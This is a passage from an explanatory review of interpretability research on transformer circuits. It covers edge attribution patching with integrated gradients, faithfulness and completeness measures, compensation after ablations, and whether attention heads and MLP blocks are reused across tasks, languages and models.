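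The evidence for the duplicate-token heads is weaker. On sequences of random tokens, these heads attended strongly to earlier occurrences of the current token. However, the researchers did not examine the weights to check that the heads compare tokens and copy positions, and they called this a gap in their validation.

### Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients

Patching requires at least one run per connection, or edge, and GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges between its heads, MLP blocks, input and output. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge from two forward runs and one backward run. For an edge from *u* to *v*, it multiplies the change in *u*'s output by the gradient of a loss *L* with respect to *v*'s input. The loss is usually the negative of the task score.

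The estimate fails where the loss is locally flat. For example, suppose the task score is 4 whenever an activation is above 1, and falls linearly to 0 as the activation falls from 1 to 0. If the activation is 2 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, patching would reduce the score by 4. But the gradient at 2 is zero, so EAP estimates the edge's effect as zero.

Hanna and colleagues addressed this by averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs, a technique called integrated gradients. The resulting method is EAP-IG:

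$$s(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \frac{k}{K}(x - x')\right)$$

Here *x* and *x′* are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted inputs, $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are *u*'s outputs on them, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient with respect to *v*'s input. A positive score means that corrupting the edge should increase the loss, so the edge supports the behaviour. Hanna and colleagues used *K* = 5.

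In the invented example, if the activation moves in proportion to the input, the five points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope of the task score is 4 at the first two points and 0 at the others, so the average slope is 1.6. Because the loss has the opposite sign, the edge's score is (0 − 2) × (−1.6) = 3.2, much closer to the true effect of 4.

To build a circuit, the researcher selects edges with large absolute scores and tests the whole set with real patching. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges. EAP gave a low score to the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP block, which EAP-IG identified as important. On IOI, with performance measured by logit difference, circuits from both approximations recovered only about 60 percent of the model's performance, while a circuit built from real patching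 scores quickly passed 80 percent. The choice of attribution method can therefore change which components a researcher tries to explain.

EAP-IG also depends on the corrupted input, as patching does. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that EAP and its variants all need a corrupted input aligned with the clean one. Such pairs are easy to produce from templates, but ordinary text rarely comes with an aligned corrupted version.

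### Faithfulness and completeness

After choosing a circuit, researchers ablate or patch everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. A common definition of faithfulness is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where *m* is the task score, *C* the circuit, *G* the full model, and ∅ the empty circuit, in which every component has its corrupted or ablated value. With invented scores of 4 for the full model, −1 for the empty circuit and 3 for the circuit, faithfulness is (3 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

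*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* points out that faithfulness can fall outside 0 to 1. If the circuit scored 5, its faithfulness would be 1.2. This can happen when a circuit leaves out heads that work against the correct answer, so a higher value doesn't always mean a better explanation. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, warn that a small gap between the clean and corrupted scores can also inflate faithfulness. If the full model scored 0.2, the empty circuit 0 and the circuit 0.5, faithfulness would be 2.5, even though the circuit's and model's scores differ by only 0.3 logits.

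Wang and colleagues reported that the IOI circuit's logit difference was 87 percent of the model's, but they didn't subtract a baseline. They also left all the MLP blocks in place. Ablating every MLP block after the first made the model unable to do the task, so the 26 heads don't account for the behaviour on their own.

A faithful circuit can also leave out components that the model uses. If a model has two identical circuits and needs only one, either one alone will be perfectly faithful. Wang and colleagues therefore tested *completeness* by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checking whether the two still performed alike. They did when the heads were removed in random sets or whole classes. But a search for the worst case found sets whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09 logits, 87 percent of the model's original lead, so the circuit was still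 missing some part of the mechanism.

If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, as Wang and colleagues propose, then repeating the correct name as well should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. Adding a sentence about John instead gave a rate of 0.4 percent, so the added length was not the cause. They acknowledged that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

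### Compensation after an ablation

The three name movers write most of the answer, yet when Wang and colleagues ablated all three together, the correct name's lead fell by only 5 percent. That result alone would make these heads look almost irrelevant.

To explain this, Wang and colleagues repeated the path patching with the name movers ablated and found that other heads had changed their outputs. They labelled eight of these heads "backup name movers". Four behaved much like name movers in the intact model. The other four had different attention patterns, and two of them attended equally to both names. The heads that normally oppose the correct answer also opposed it less, and one began to support it. Wang and colleagues suggested that the model learned this redundancy from dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, but they did not test the idea.

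The loss after an ablation is the component's direct effect minus whatever other components restore. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later components restored about 70 percent of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a head that contributes 2 logits would lower the score by only 0.6. A small loss can therefore mean that a component does little or that others have compensated for its removal. Measuring the direct effects of the remaining heads before and after the ablation, or ablating the component together with its suspected backups, can help distinguish the two.

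### The same tests in other model families

Some researchers use a shorter procedure, in which they select heads whose attention pattern fits the expected role and then ablate them as a group. Xu (2026) tested whether this gives consistent answers in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, using three models with about a billion active parameters each. Two of them, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, are ordinary transformers trained on different data. The third, OLMoE, is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP parameters for each token.

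Besides IOI, the tasks were completing a year range with a later year (greater-than), continuing a sequence such as the days of the week (successor), and recalling which city a named person lives in (variable binding). Xu ablated each selected head by replacing its output with the batch average. As a control, he ablated the same number of random heads from the same layers. For the heads selected for particular tasks, he repeated this control with ten random draws.

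The table gives the group that Xu identified as most important in each case, with the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Previous-token heads, −82 | S-inhibition heads, −32 | Name movers, −18 |
| Greater-than | Heads attending to the start year, −69 | Heads attending to the start year, −1, but the logit difference fell by 2.0 | Previous-token heads, −6 |
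| Successor | Heads selected for attending to the current item, −38 | Heads selected for attending to the current item, −81 | Previous-token heads, −58 |
| Variable binding | Heads attending to the cities, after filtering, −16 | Previous-token heads, −32 | Previous-token heads, −38 |

All three models preferred the correct name on nearly every IOI prompt, but a different group of heads mattered most in each. Xu concludes that researchers should look for the circuit separately in every model. He also makes a stronger claim, that no two of the twelve cases share the same main group with a similar effect. This is doubtful for variable binding, where OLMo and OLMoE both depended on previous-token heads to a similar degree.

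The random controls show how general damage can be mistaken for evidence of a task-specific role. In OLMo, ablating the five successor heads reduced the model's accuracy to zero. But all five were in the first layer, and ablating five random heads from that layer lowered accuracy by 57.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 18.1. Much of the apparent effect therefore comes from disrupting the first layer.

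Selecting heads by their attention patterns also picked out heads that interfered with the task. In Pythia, removing the five heads chosen for variable binding raised accuracy from 49.0 to 86.4 percent. Four of them attended mostly to the first token of the text and only secondarily to the cities. When Xu excluded such heads from the selection, removing the selected heads reduced accuracy. The same exclusion failed in OLMo, where some of the first-token heads helped with the task, so Xu recommends ablating each selected head individually.

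The measured effect of an ablation also depends on the choice of score. In OLMoE, ablating the S-inhibition heads left IOI accuracy almost unchanged but reduced the correct name's lead from 3.95 logits to 0.95. A researcher who measured only accuracy would have concluded that these heads had little effect on the task.

The results are strong evidence against using attention patterns to transfer a circuit from one model to another. They are weaker evidence that the models use different algorithms, because the groups contained different numbers of heads and Xu tested only one trained copy of each model. Other components could also compensate for an ablated group and hide its role. Ablating Pythia's name movers alone raised IOI accuracy by 7 points, and Xu concluded that they merely read an answer that earlier layers had already computed. But ablating them together with the S-inhibition heads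 reduced accuracy by 53 points, compared with 33 for the S-inhibition heads alone. The name movers therefore seem to contribute when the S-inhibition heads are missing.

Even a model's baseline accuracy depends on how it is tested. Xu excluded GPT-2 Small because it preferred the correct name only 57 percent of the time on his sentences. Wang and colleagues measured 99.3 percent, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7 percent accuracy. The weights are the same, so the differences must come from the prompts, the scoring or the way the researchers ran the model.

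### Why the role is limited to the task

Patching and ablation measure an effect on particular inputs, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the results don't support claims about the model's behaviour on other inputs. In IOI, every correct answer is a name that occurred earlier in the sentence, so "copies names", "copies any word it attends to" and "copies the object of a verb" could all describe a head equally well. The copying test on the name movers' weights can't distinguish between these descriptions, because Wang and colleagues applied it only to names.

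A component's effect can also change sign from one kind of input to another, as with the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 Small. In OLMoE, ablating the previous-token heads lowered accuracy by 58 points on successor sequences but raised it by 26 points on IOI. Other researchers have since tested whether other tasks reuse the IOI circuit.

A head can perform the same operation in two tasks while later components use its output differently. On repeated sequences of random tokens, GPT-2 Small's induction heads raise the logit of the token that followed the current token the first time. In IOI, the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as a signal of where the repeated name first occurred. Someone who studied only IOI might call the induction heads detectors of repeated names, and would not predict that they continue a sequence.

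## Comparing a component's role in two tasks

A full argument that a component does the same job in two tasks has four steps:

1. Find the circuit for each task separately, using the same method and the same threshold for including a component.
2. Match the components. Within one model, a match is literally the same head. Between two models, it is a head that plays the same role.
3. Compare what the matched components attend to and what they write.
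4. Use one circuit to predict how an intervention will affect the other task, and test the prediction.

Many comparisons stop before the intervention, and their conclusions then rest on resemblance.

### Measuring overlap

The usual measure is Jaccard overlap, or intersection over union. It divides the number of components that two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them:

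$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If two circuits of ten heads share five, their union has fifteen heads and the Jaccard overlap is 5/15 = 0.33. Another measure, intersection over minimum, divides by the size of the smaller circuit instead and gives 5/10 = 0.5. The two measures differ most when one circuit is much larger than the other. If a circuit of 5 heads lies entirely inside a circuit of 50, the Jaccard overlap is only 0.1, while the intersection over minimum is 1.

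Both numbers depend on the threshold for including a component, and neither reflects how much each component contributes or in which direction. Some researchers therefore correlate importance in one task with importance in the other across all heads.

### Names and colours in GPT-2 Medium

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) contains the best-known comparison, between indirect object identification (IOI) and a task called Colored Objects. A Colored Objects prompt might describe a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask what colour the pencil is. The prompt begins with an example question and its answer, which was enough to make the model always answer with one of the three colours.

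GPT-2 Small did badly on Colored Objects, so they used GPT-2 Medium. Even this model answered only 49.6 percent of 1,000 prompts correctly, where guessing among the three colours would give 33 percent. They applied path patching to both tasks and found circuits with similar steps:

| Step | IOI | Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repetition | Duplicate-token and induction heads detect the repeated name | Largely the same heads detect that the question repeats an object |
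| Direct the mover heads | Inhibition heads steer them away from the repeated name | Content-gatherer heads tell them which object the question is about |
| Write the answer | Mover heads copy the other name | Largely the same heads copy a colour |
| Lower a wrong answer | A negative mover head lowers the repeated name's logit | The same head has little effect |

Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2 percent of heads at each stage of path patching and reported that the two circuits share 25 of 32 heads, or 78 percent. They don't say exactly what the 32 counts, but it is evidently every head that appears in at least one circuit, which makes 78 percent the Jaccard overlap. Besides the 25 shared heads, they list three inhibition heads and the negative mover head that appear only in the IOI circuit, and three content-gatherer heads that appear only in the Colored Objects circuit, for a total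 of 32. The circuits would then have 29 and 28 heads. Two random sets of those sizes, drawn from the model's 384 heads, would share about two.

The shared mover heads also behave similarly in both tasks. The more a head attends to a word, the more its output raises that word's logit. "Copies names" is therefore too narrow a description of these heads.

To test the content-gatherer heads, the researchers stopped them from attending to the question from the final position. Accuracy fell to 35 percent, close to guessing, but was 49.9 percent when they did the same to three random heads from the same layers. Blocking attention to the object's name alone was enough to cause the drop, while blocking attention to the word "color" did not lower accuracy, although the heads also attend strongly to that word.

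### Heads that are active without helping

The inhibition heads are not part of the Colored Objects circuit, but they are still active on these prompts. They attend to the three colours and to the answer in the worked example, which are reasonable places for an inhibition signal, but they spread their attention over right and wrong colours alike. The signal is therefore too noisy to help direct the mover heads to the correct colour. When Merullo and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from another prompt, the correct colour's lead grew by 1 to 3 percent, so the heads were slightly harmful. A researcher who looked only at their activity would have wrongly included them in the circuit.

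One possible reason is that information about the question arrives too late for the inhibition heads to use, since the content-gatherer heads are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13. The researchers offer this only as speculation.

### Repairing the Colored Objects circuit

If the inhibition heads can work on colours as they do on names, making them attend to the wrong colours should reduce the mover heads' attention to those colours. Merullo and colleagues tested this by overriding the attention of the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head at the final position. They forced each head to split its attention equally between the two wrong colours, and left the model's weights unchanged.

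| Heads adjusted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The adjustment caused no new mistakes. But the rise in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had to know the right answer to pick out the two wrong colours. The negative mover head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so making it attend to the wrong colours would raise accuracy even if the tasks shared nothing else.

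The changes in the mover heads are better evidence. On the 496 prompts the model had already answered correctly, the heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7 percent on average, and their attention to the correct colour rose by 2.7 percent. Their direct contribution to the correct colour's lead roughly tripled. One inhibition head also affects the logits directly, but the researchers judged this effect too small to explain the improvement.

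The experiment supports the claim that the connection from the inhibition heads to the mover heads works for colours as well as names. It doesn't show that the model normally uses this connection to answer questions about colours, because the unmodified inhibition heads don't send a useful signal.

The overlap also shrinks in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task. The two lists shared five heads in GPT-2 Large, a Jaccard overlap of 0.33, and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet four of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL also behaved as mover heads on Colored Objects. A larger model may have several heads that can perform the same operation and use different ones in different tasks, so an overlap of zero doesn't rule out a shared algorithm.

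### Continuing numerals, number words and months

The sequences "1, 2, 3", "one, two, three" and "January, February, March" use different words but have the same order. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) looked for a shared circuit for such sequences in GPT-2 Small. Their prompts put sequence members in short sentences, such as "Kyle born in February. Bob born in March", and the corrupted prompts replaced the members with random ones of the same type. For each task, they removed components one at a time as long as the logit difference stayed above 80 percent of the full model's.

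They then ran each circuit on all three tasks, ablating everything outside it. The table gives the logit difference as a percentage of the full model's.

| Circuit | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81.0 | 48.4 | 113.5 |
| Number words | 87.4 | 81.1 | 103.6 |
| Months | 43.7 | 32.4 | 80.3 |
| IOI | −6.7 | −15.8 | −9.2 |

The numerals circuit is enough to continue sequences of months, but the months circuit recovers less than half of the model's performance on numerals. Jaccard overlap would not show this asymmetry, because it is the same in both directions. The IOI circuit is a useful control, because it includes every MLP block and still favours the wrong answer on all three tasks.

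Four heads mattered in every sequence task, and removing any one of them from a circuit lowered performance by at least 27 percent. To find out what one of them responds to, Lan and colleagues mixed months in order with numerals in random order. The head attended from month to month but not from numeral to numeral, so it seems to detect members of an ordered sequence rather than words of the same type.

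Another shared head seems to produce the next member of a sequence. Lan and colleagues adapted the copying test that Wang and colleagues had used on the name movers to check whether the head's weights turn a number into the one that follows. For numerals from 1 to 97, the next number was among the head's top five tokens 87 percent of the time, compared with an average of 3 percent across all heads. Given a month, however, the head did not produce the next month. For "February", it produced "third". The head may therefore move one place along an ordered list in all three tasks, while another component turns the result back into a month. Lan and colleagues do not identify which component would do this.

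The researchers also tested whether similar heads matter to arithmetic in Llama-2-7B, a larger model from Meta. When they zeroed the roughly 80 to 90 heads in any one sequence circuit, the model failed 98 to 100 percent of the two-digit additions it had previously solved, compared with 33 percent when they removed 100 random heads. This is weak evidence of a shared arithmetic operation, because they had selected the circuit heads for their importance, and some of those heads may matter to almost any prompt. A better control would be to remove the same number of heads that are important to an unrelated task.

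### The same grammar in different languages

Translation changes nearly every word of a prompt but can preserve the task. In *The Same but Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) translated IOI sentences into Chinese and ran both versions through BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model. For 50 prompts in each language, they recorded how often each head made a sizeable contribution to the residual stream. These frequencies had a correlation of 0.72 between English and Chinese, and 0.48 between English IOI and an English past-tense task, so a good part of the similarity probably comes from heads that are active in many tasks. Path patching and tests of individual heads showed that mostly the same heads had the same roles in both languages.

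They also compared two separately trained models, GPT-2 Small for English and a small model called CPM for Chinese. Head numbers don't correspond across separately trained models, so only the heads' roles can be matched. Most roles did match, including detecting the repeated name and copying the other one. One difference was that only GPT-2 had heads that lower the logits of names in general, while CPM had a head that specifically lowers the logit of the repeated name.

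In the past-tense task, English changes "walk" to "walked" after "yesterday", but Chinese leaves the verb unchanged. In Qwen2-0.5B, another multilingual model, three heads that promote the verb mattered in both languages. Two other heads, which promote past-tense words, were often active in English but not in Chinese. When Zhang and colleagues removed the last few MLP blocks, the share of English prompts with the correct verb as the top prediction fell from 58 to 18 percent. In Chinese, it stayed at about 25 percent. This low baseline makes the Chinese result less certain, but the pattern fits a shared circuit with extra parts for English grammar.

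English and Spanish also share a mechanism for subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2B. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) found that the same attention head produces a signal for singular or plural in both languages. Adding the English plural direction to the model's activations on Spanish sentences changed the predicted verb from singular to plural, and subtracting it did the reverse. This is strong evidence for a shared mechanism because a signal found in one language had the predicted effect in the other.

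*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) makes a wider comparison, across 29 languages and five model families. The researchers patched each head's output between prompts with different subjects and correlated the effects across languages. The same heads tended to matter in languages whose verbs change with the subject, and those heads also had similar attention patterns. English verbs change mainly after "he", "she" or "it", and in those cases English resembled the inflecting languages more closely. However, the main analysis ignored the sign of each effect, so a head that made the right form more likely in one language and less likely in another would count as a match.

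### Combining circuits for string edits

If circuits are reusable building blocks, researchers might be able to combine them. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (*Circuit Compositions*, 2024) trained a small transformer on ten string-editing operations. For example, *copy* returns A B C D unchanged, *echo* repeats the last symbol, *repeat* returns the whole string twice, *swap* exchanges the first and last symbols, and *reverse* reverses the order. For each operation, they searched for the smallest set of individual activations that preserved the model's output when they replaced every other activation with its average value.

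The *repeat* circuit could also copy strings, with 90 percent accuracy, but the *copy* circuit could not repeat them. How well a circuit appeared to transfer to another task also depended on which symbols the researchers scored. On *swap*, the *copy* circuit had a faithfulness of 0.64 over the whole output, where 1 means that its predictions match the full model's. But both tasks leave the middle of the string unchanged. On the symbols where the correct answers differ, the circuit's faithfulness fell to 0.01.

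Overlap between circuits was again a poor predictor of how well they did on other tasks. Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard overlap between 0.20 and 0.30. The circuits for *reverse*, *swap* and *shift* (which moves the first symbol to the end) overlapped more, at 0.36 to 0.42, yet they did worse on other tasks than most of the remaining circuits. Ablating the excluded activations by setting them to zero instead of their average produced noticeably different circuits for the same operation.

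Mondorf and colleagues then kept every activation that belonged to either of two circuits. On *echo*, the *repeat* circuit alone had 6 percent accuracy and the *reverse* circuit alone had 0 percent, but the two combined reached 78 percent. Combining the *swap* and *repeat* circuits gave 56 percent accuracy on *reverse*, compared with 27 percent for *swap* alone and 12 percent for *repeat* alone. But the same combination had 0 percent accuracy on *repeat*, compared with 86 percent for the *repeat* circuit alone.

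Real building blocks should keep their original functions when combined. A combined circuit contains more of the full model than either circuit alone. The full model already performs *echo* almost perfectly, so some of the new ability may come from restoring more of the network. Adding the same number of activations from outside the second circuit would test this explanation.

### A small stock of general operations?

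The strongest argument for general operations is that responding to very different prompts takes the same few steps, such as finding an earlier occurrence, choosing among candidates and copying one to the output. If networks reuse these steps, researchers could study a limited number of operations instead of a new circuit for every task.

Several results are consistent with this. Merullo and colleagues found that four of the seven mover heads that GPT-2 Medium uses to name a country's capital also belong to the IOI and Colored Objects circuits. The capital isn't in the prompt, so the heads can't be copying a visible word. Early MLP blocks apparently add information to the country's position, and the mover heads extract the capital from it. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studied models' tendency to reuse words from the prompt. Searches based on different relations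 between words returned different sets of heads, but repeatedly recovered a component whose effect carried over to other relations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reported that previous-token heads were disproportionately common among the heads shared by circuits found with different kinds of input.

These studies show that similar tasks can share mechanisms, but not how common such sharing is across a model's abilities, because researchers mostly compared tasks that already looked alike. Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects because it seemed to need the same strategy as IOI. Lan and colleagues also examined decreasing sequences and the alphabet, found more differences than similarities, and focused on the three tasks that matched. Mondorf and colleagues used a dataset designed around operations that combine. High overlap can also occur between tasks with no obvious connection,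 which makes overlap harder to interpret.

The set of heads identified for a task can change with the prompting style. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) gave models the same tasks in two styles and found that, on average, 73 percent of the heads in one class appeared in both. It also warns that a head shared by different tasks may produce a different output in each.

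*Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) tested this by keeping the facts in a prompt fixed and changing only the question. The prompts stated which links existed between points A, B and C. One question asked whether a path led from A through B to C, and the other asked whether A had a direct link to C. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, the same small change to one head's output had more than twice as much effect on a particular later head under the direct-link question as under the path question.

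In two larger models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, the researchers switched the model from reading one fact to reading another by adding a vector to its early activations, without changing the text. The same heads then responded to the other fact, and their effects on later heads changed too. To check the change in effects, the researchers predicted a later head's response from the change in an earlier one. Compared with averaging the two conditions, using measurements from the current condition reduced the squared error by 53.6 percent in Gemma but only 5.0 percent in Qwen. "Reads the fact that the question asks about" could describe these heads in both conditions, but that description isn't enough to predict how their influence on later heads changes.

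## Testing whether a shared circuit is specific to any task

The circuits for names and colours in GPT-2 Medium share 78 percent of their heads. This could be because both tasks involve choosing one of several words and copying it. It could also be because the model needs many of those heads for almost any prompt, in which case the circuit for an unrelated task, such as addition, would contain them too. Comparing two similar tasks can't distinguish these explanations. Researchers have to compare tasks with little in common as well, and check whether removing a task's own circuit harms performance on that task more than removing another task's circuit does.

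### Measuring consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani start by finding a separate circuit for every prompt. They score each component on prompt *i* and put the top *K* percent in the circuit $C_i$. The task circuit $S_P$ consists of the components that appear in at least *P* percent of these circuits. Consistency is the average share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task circuit:

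$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

In this invented example with four prompts, M stands for an MLP block and H for a head. At *P* = 75, the task circuit is M1, M2 and H1, because each appears in at least three of the four circuits.

| Prompt | Circuit for the prompt | Share in the task circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | M1, M2, H1, H2 | 3/4 |
| 2 | M1, M2, H1, H3 | 3/4 |
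| 3 | M1, M2, H1, H4 | 3/4 |
| 4 | M1, M2, H5, H6 | 2/4 |

Reuse@75 is the average of the last column, 0.69. At *P* = 100 only M1 and M2 qualify, and reuse falls to 0.5.

Components can recur on every prompt without mattering to the answer, so Li and Subramani also ablate the task circuit. Because removing any large part of a model does some harm, they compare the result with ablating a control, a random set from outside the circuit with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks. *Necessity* is the extra accuracy lost when they ablate the circuit instead of the control, divided by the intact model's accuracy.

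The *specificity gap* replaces the random control with the circuits of other tasks. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the fall in accuracy on task *A* after ablating task *B*'s circuit, and there are *T* tasks, the gap for *A* is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

Suppose a model answers 90 percent of the prompts for task *A* correctly. Accuracy falls to 80 percent after ablating a matched control, to 30 percent after ablating *A*'s circuit, and to 35 and 45 percent after ablating the circuits of two other tasks. Necessity is (80 − 30)/90 = 0.56, so *A*'s circuit looks important. But ablating it lowers accuracy by 60 points, while ablating the other two lowers it by 50 points on average, so the specificity gap is only 10 points.

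### Six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani's tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification (IOI), multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the two sets of ARC science questions. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each task, they used 1,000 prompts to find circuits and 200 others to measure accuracy.

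They scored components with EAP-IG and with a second method, relevance patching (RelP). RelP also multiplies an activation difference by a gradient, but it modifies the gradient, for example by treating attention weights as constants. These are the results for *K* = 10 and *P* = 50, with zero ablation:

| Units and scoring method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap, in points |
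|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

Under EAP-IG, the same heads and MLP blocks recur on most prompts of a task, but ablating another task's circuit does almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. The neurons that recur across prompts are fairly specific to the task, but they make up only about 4 percent of the neurons in a typical prompt's circuit. Mean ablation gave similar results. Under EAP-IG, ablating the task's own circuit did more damage than ablating another task's, by 1.6 points for heads and MLP blocks and 36.1 points for neurons.

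High reuse is therefore poor evidence that a circuit describes how a model does a task. Li and Subramani also followed a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, through training. Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion of about 4 trillion tokens, then declined. Accuracy on addition, the science questions and the colour questions was still near chance at that point, so the recurring components can't have formed a working mechanism for those tasks.

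### Why almost any circuit mattered to every task

Most of the overlap comes from MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 26 of them, and its EAP-IG circuits include roughly 19 to 24 of these but hardly any attention heads. Two sets of 21 blocks chosen at random from the 26 would share about 17, a Jaccard overlap of 0.68. Li and Subramani measured overlaps of 0.62 to 1.00 in the two Gemma models. Much of this overlap occurs because MLP blocks score higher than heads on every task.

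The prevalence of MLP blocks also causes a problem for the matched control. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit contains all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, so none are left for a control of the same composition. The necessity score then compares removing every MLP block with a milder intervention, so it probably overstates how much the circuit matters to addition in particular.

Removing so many blocks can also hide specificity. Once an ablation has reduced a model to guessing, further damage no longer lowers its accuracy, so the specificity gap shrinks towards zero regardless of which components the circuits contain. Some of the results fit this explanation. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1 percent of components, the addition circuit was specific in most models. In Gemma 2 2B, the RelP circuits contained at most about 11 MLP blocks, and the gap was 13.1 points, compared with 0.4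 under EAP-IG. The gap for neurons also shrank as the circuits grew, from 29.4 points at *K* = 10 to 18.1 at *K* = 30.

Li and Subramani intersected the circuits for all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B and found 17 shared components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head placed 76 percent of its attention on the marker that begins every text, a common pattern called an attention sink. Another attended mainly to the words that matter in each task, placing 34 percent of its attention on the digits in addition and 47 percent on the names in IOI. The third divided its attention between the starting marker and the prompt, and attended to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions.

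Li and Subramani call this preliminary evidence of general-purpose machinery. They looked only at where the heads attended on 16 prompts per task, so the heads could still write different information in each task. They did not analyse the 14 MLP blocks, which might each perform one general step or several unrelated ones. Each block has thousands of neurons, so two tasks can depend on the same block but use different neurons in it.

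Tasks that share a core of components could still each have some components of their own. Li and Subramani tested this by taking the components that appeared on every prompt and dividing each pair of circuits into a shared part and the parts exclusive to one task. Removing the components exclusive to addition eliminated 95 percent of the accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks. For the remaining tasks, removing the exclusive components harmed other tasks about as much as the task they belonged to, or more. Addition therefore seems to have some specific components, even though they did not show up in the specificity gap for whole circuits.

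### Neurons and SAE features

The neuron circuit for IOI is an exception to the general result, because ablating it left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani's further experiments on SAE features of the residual stream in Gemma 2 2B suggest a possible reason. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across IOI prompts didn't affect accuracy either. But when they instead ablated the top 10 percent of features on each prompt, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20, leaving it with almost no probability.

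They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt. This makes sense because the names change each time. However, the second ablation removed roughly 1,100 to 3,100 features per prompt, so part of its larger effect may come from the number of features removed. Ablating the same number of features from another prompt's circuit would be a fairer comparison.

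In Gemma 2 2B, SAE features were about as specific as neurons but far less consistent than heads and MLP blocks, although researchers train SAEs to find units with a single meaning. The specificity gap was 28.3 percent of baseline accuracy for features and 29.7 percent for neurons. Mean reuse was 17.3 percent for features and 9.4 percent for neurons, with most of the difference coming from addition. Reuse for heads and MLP blocks was at least 91 percent on every task. The main advantage of features was that their circuits were smaller, averaging 226 features per task compared with 2,242 neurons.

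This result covers one small model. The SAEs did not reconstruct up to 53 percent of the variance in some layers. Li and Subramani left the unreconstructed part of the activations in place during ablation, so they did not test the effect of removing any task-specific information it contained.

### Two methods, one task

EAP-IG and RelP often select different components for the same task. In Li and Subramani's experiments, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. On average, switching from EAP-IG to RelP therefore changed the circuit more than switching tasks under EAP-IG did.

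An overlap of 0.56 therefore doesn't show that two tasks share 56% of a mechanism, because some of the overlap comes from the scoring method, which tends to rank the same components highly on any prompt. Comparing overlaps from papers that used different methods also makes little sense. Within one paper, an overlap is more informative alongside the overlaps between unrelated tasks, between circuits found on separate halves of the same data, and between random sets with the same composition.

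Neurons do better by this standard. The two methods' neuron circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.16, while circuits for different tasks overlapped by no more than 0.12 on average. The exception was the two similar ARC sets, whose circuits overlapped by 0.35 to 0.56 under both methods.

The disagreement also affects which circuit to explain. Both methods support the conclusion that neurons are more specific than whole MLP blocks and heads, but they give different lists of components for a given task. Someone who wants to describe the mechanism for addition would need another test to choose between them.

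### Language and arithmetic

Kisako and colleagues concluded that circuits for arithmetic and language are largely separate, which seems to contradict Li and Subramani's conclusion. They compared ten tasks in five models, from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each task, they used EAP-IG to find the highest-scoring 2.5 percent of *edges*.

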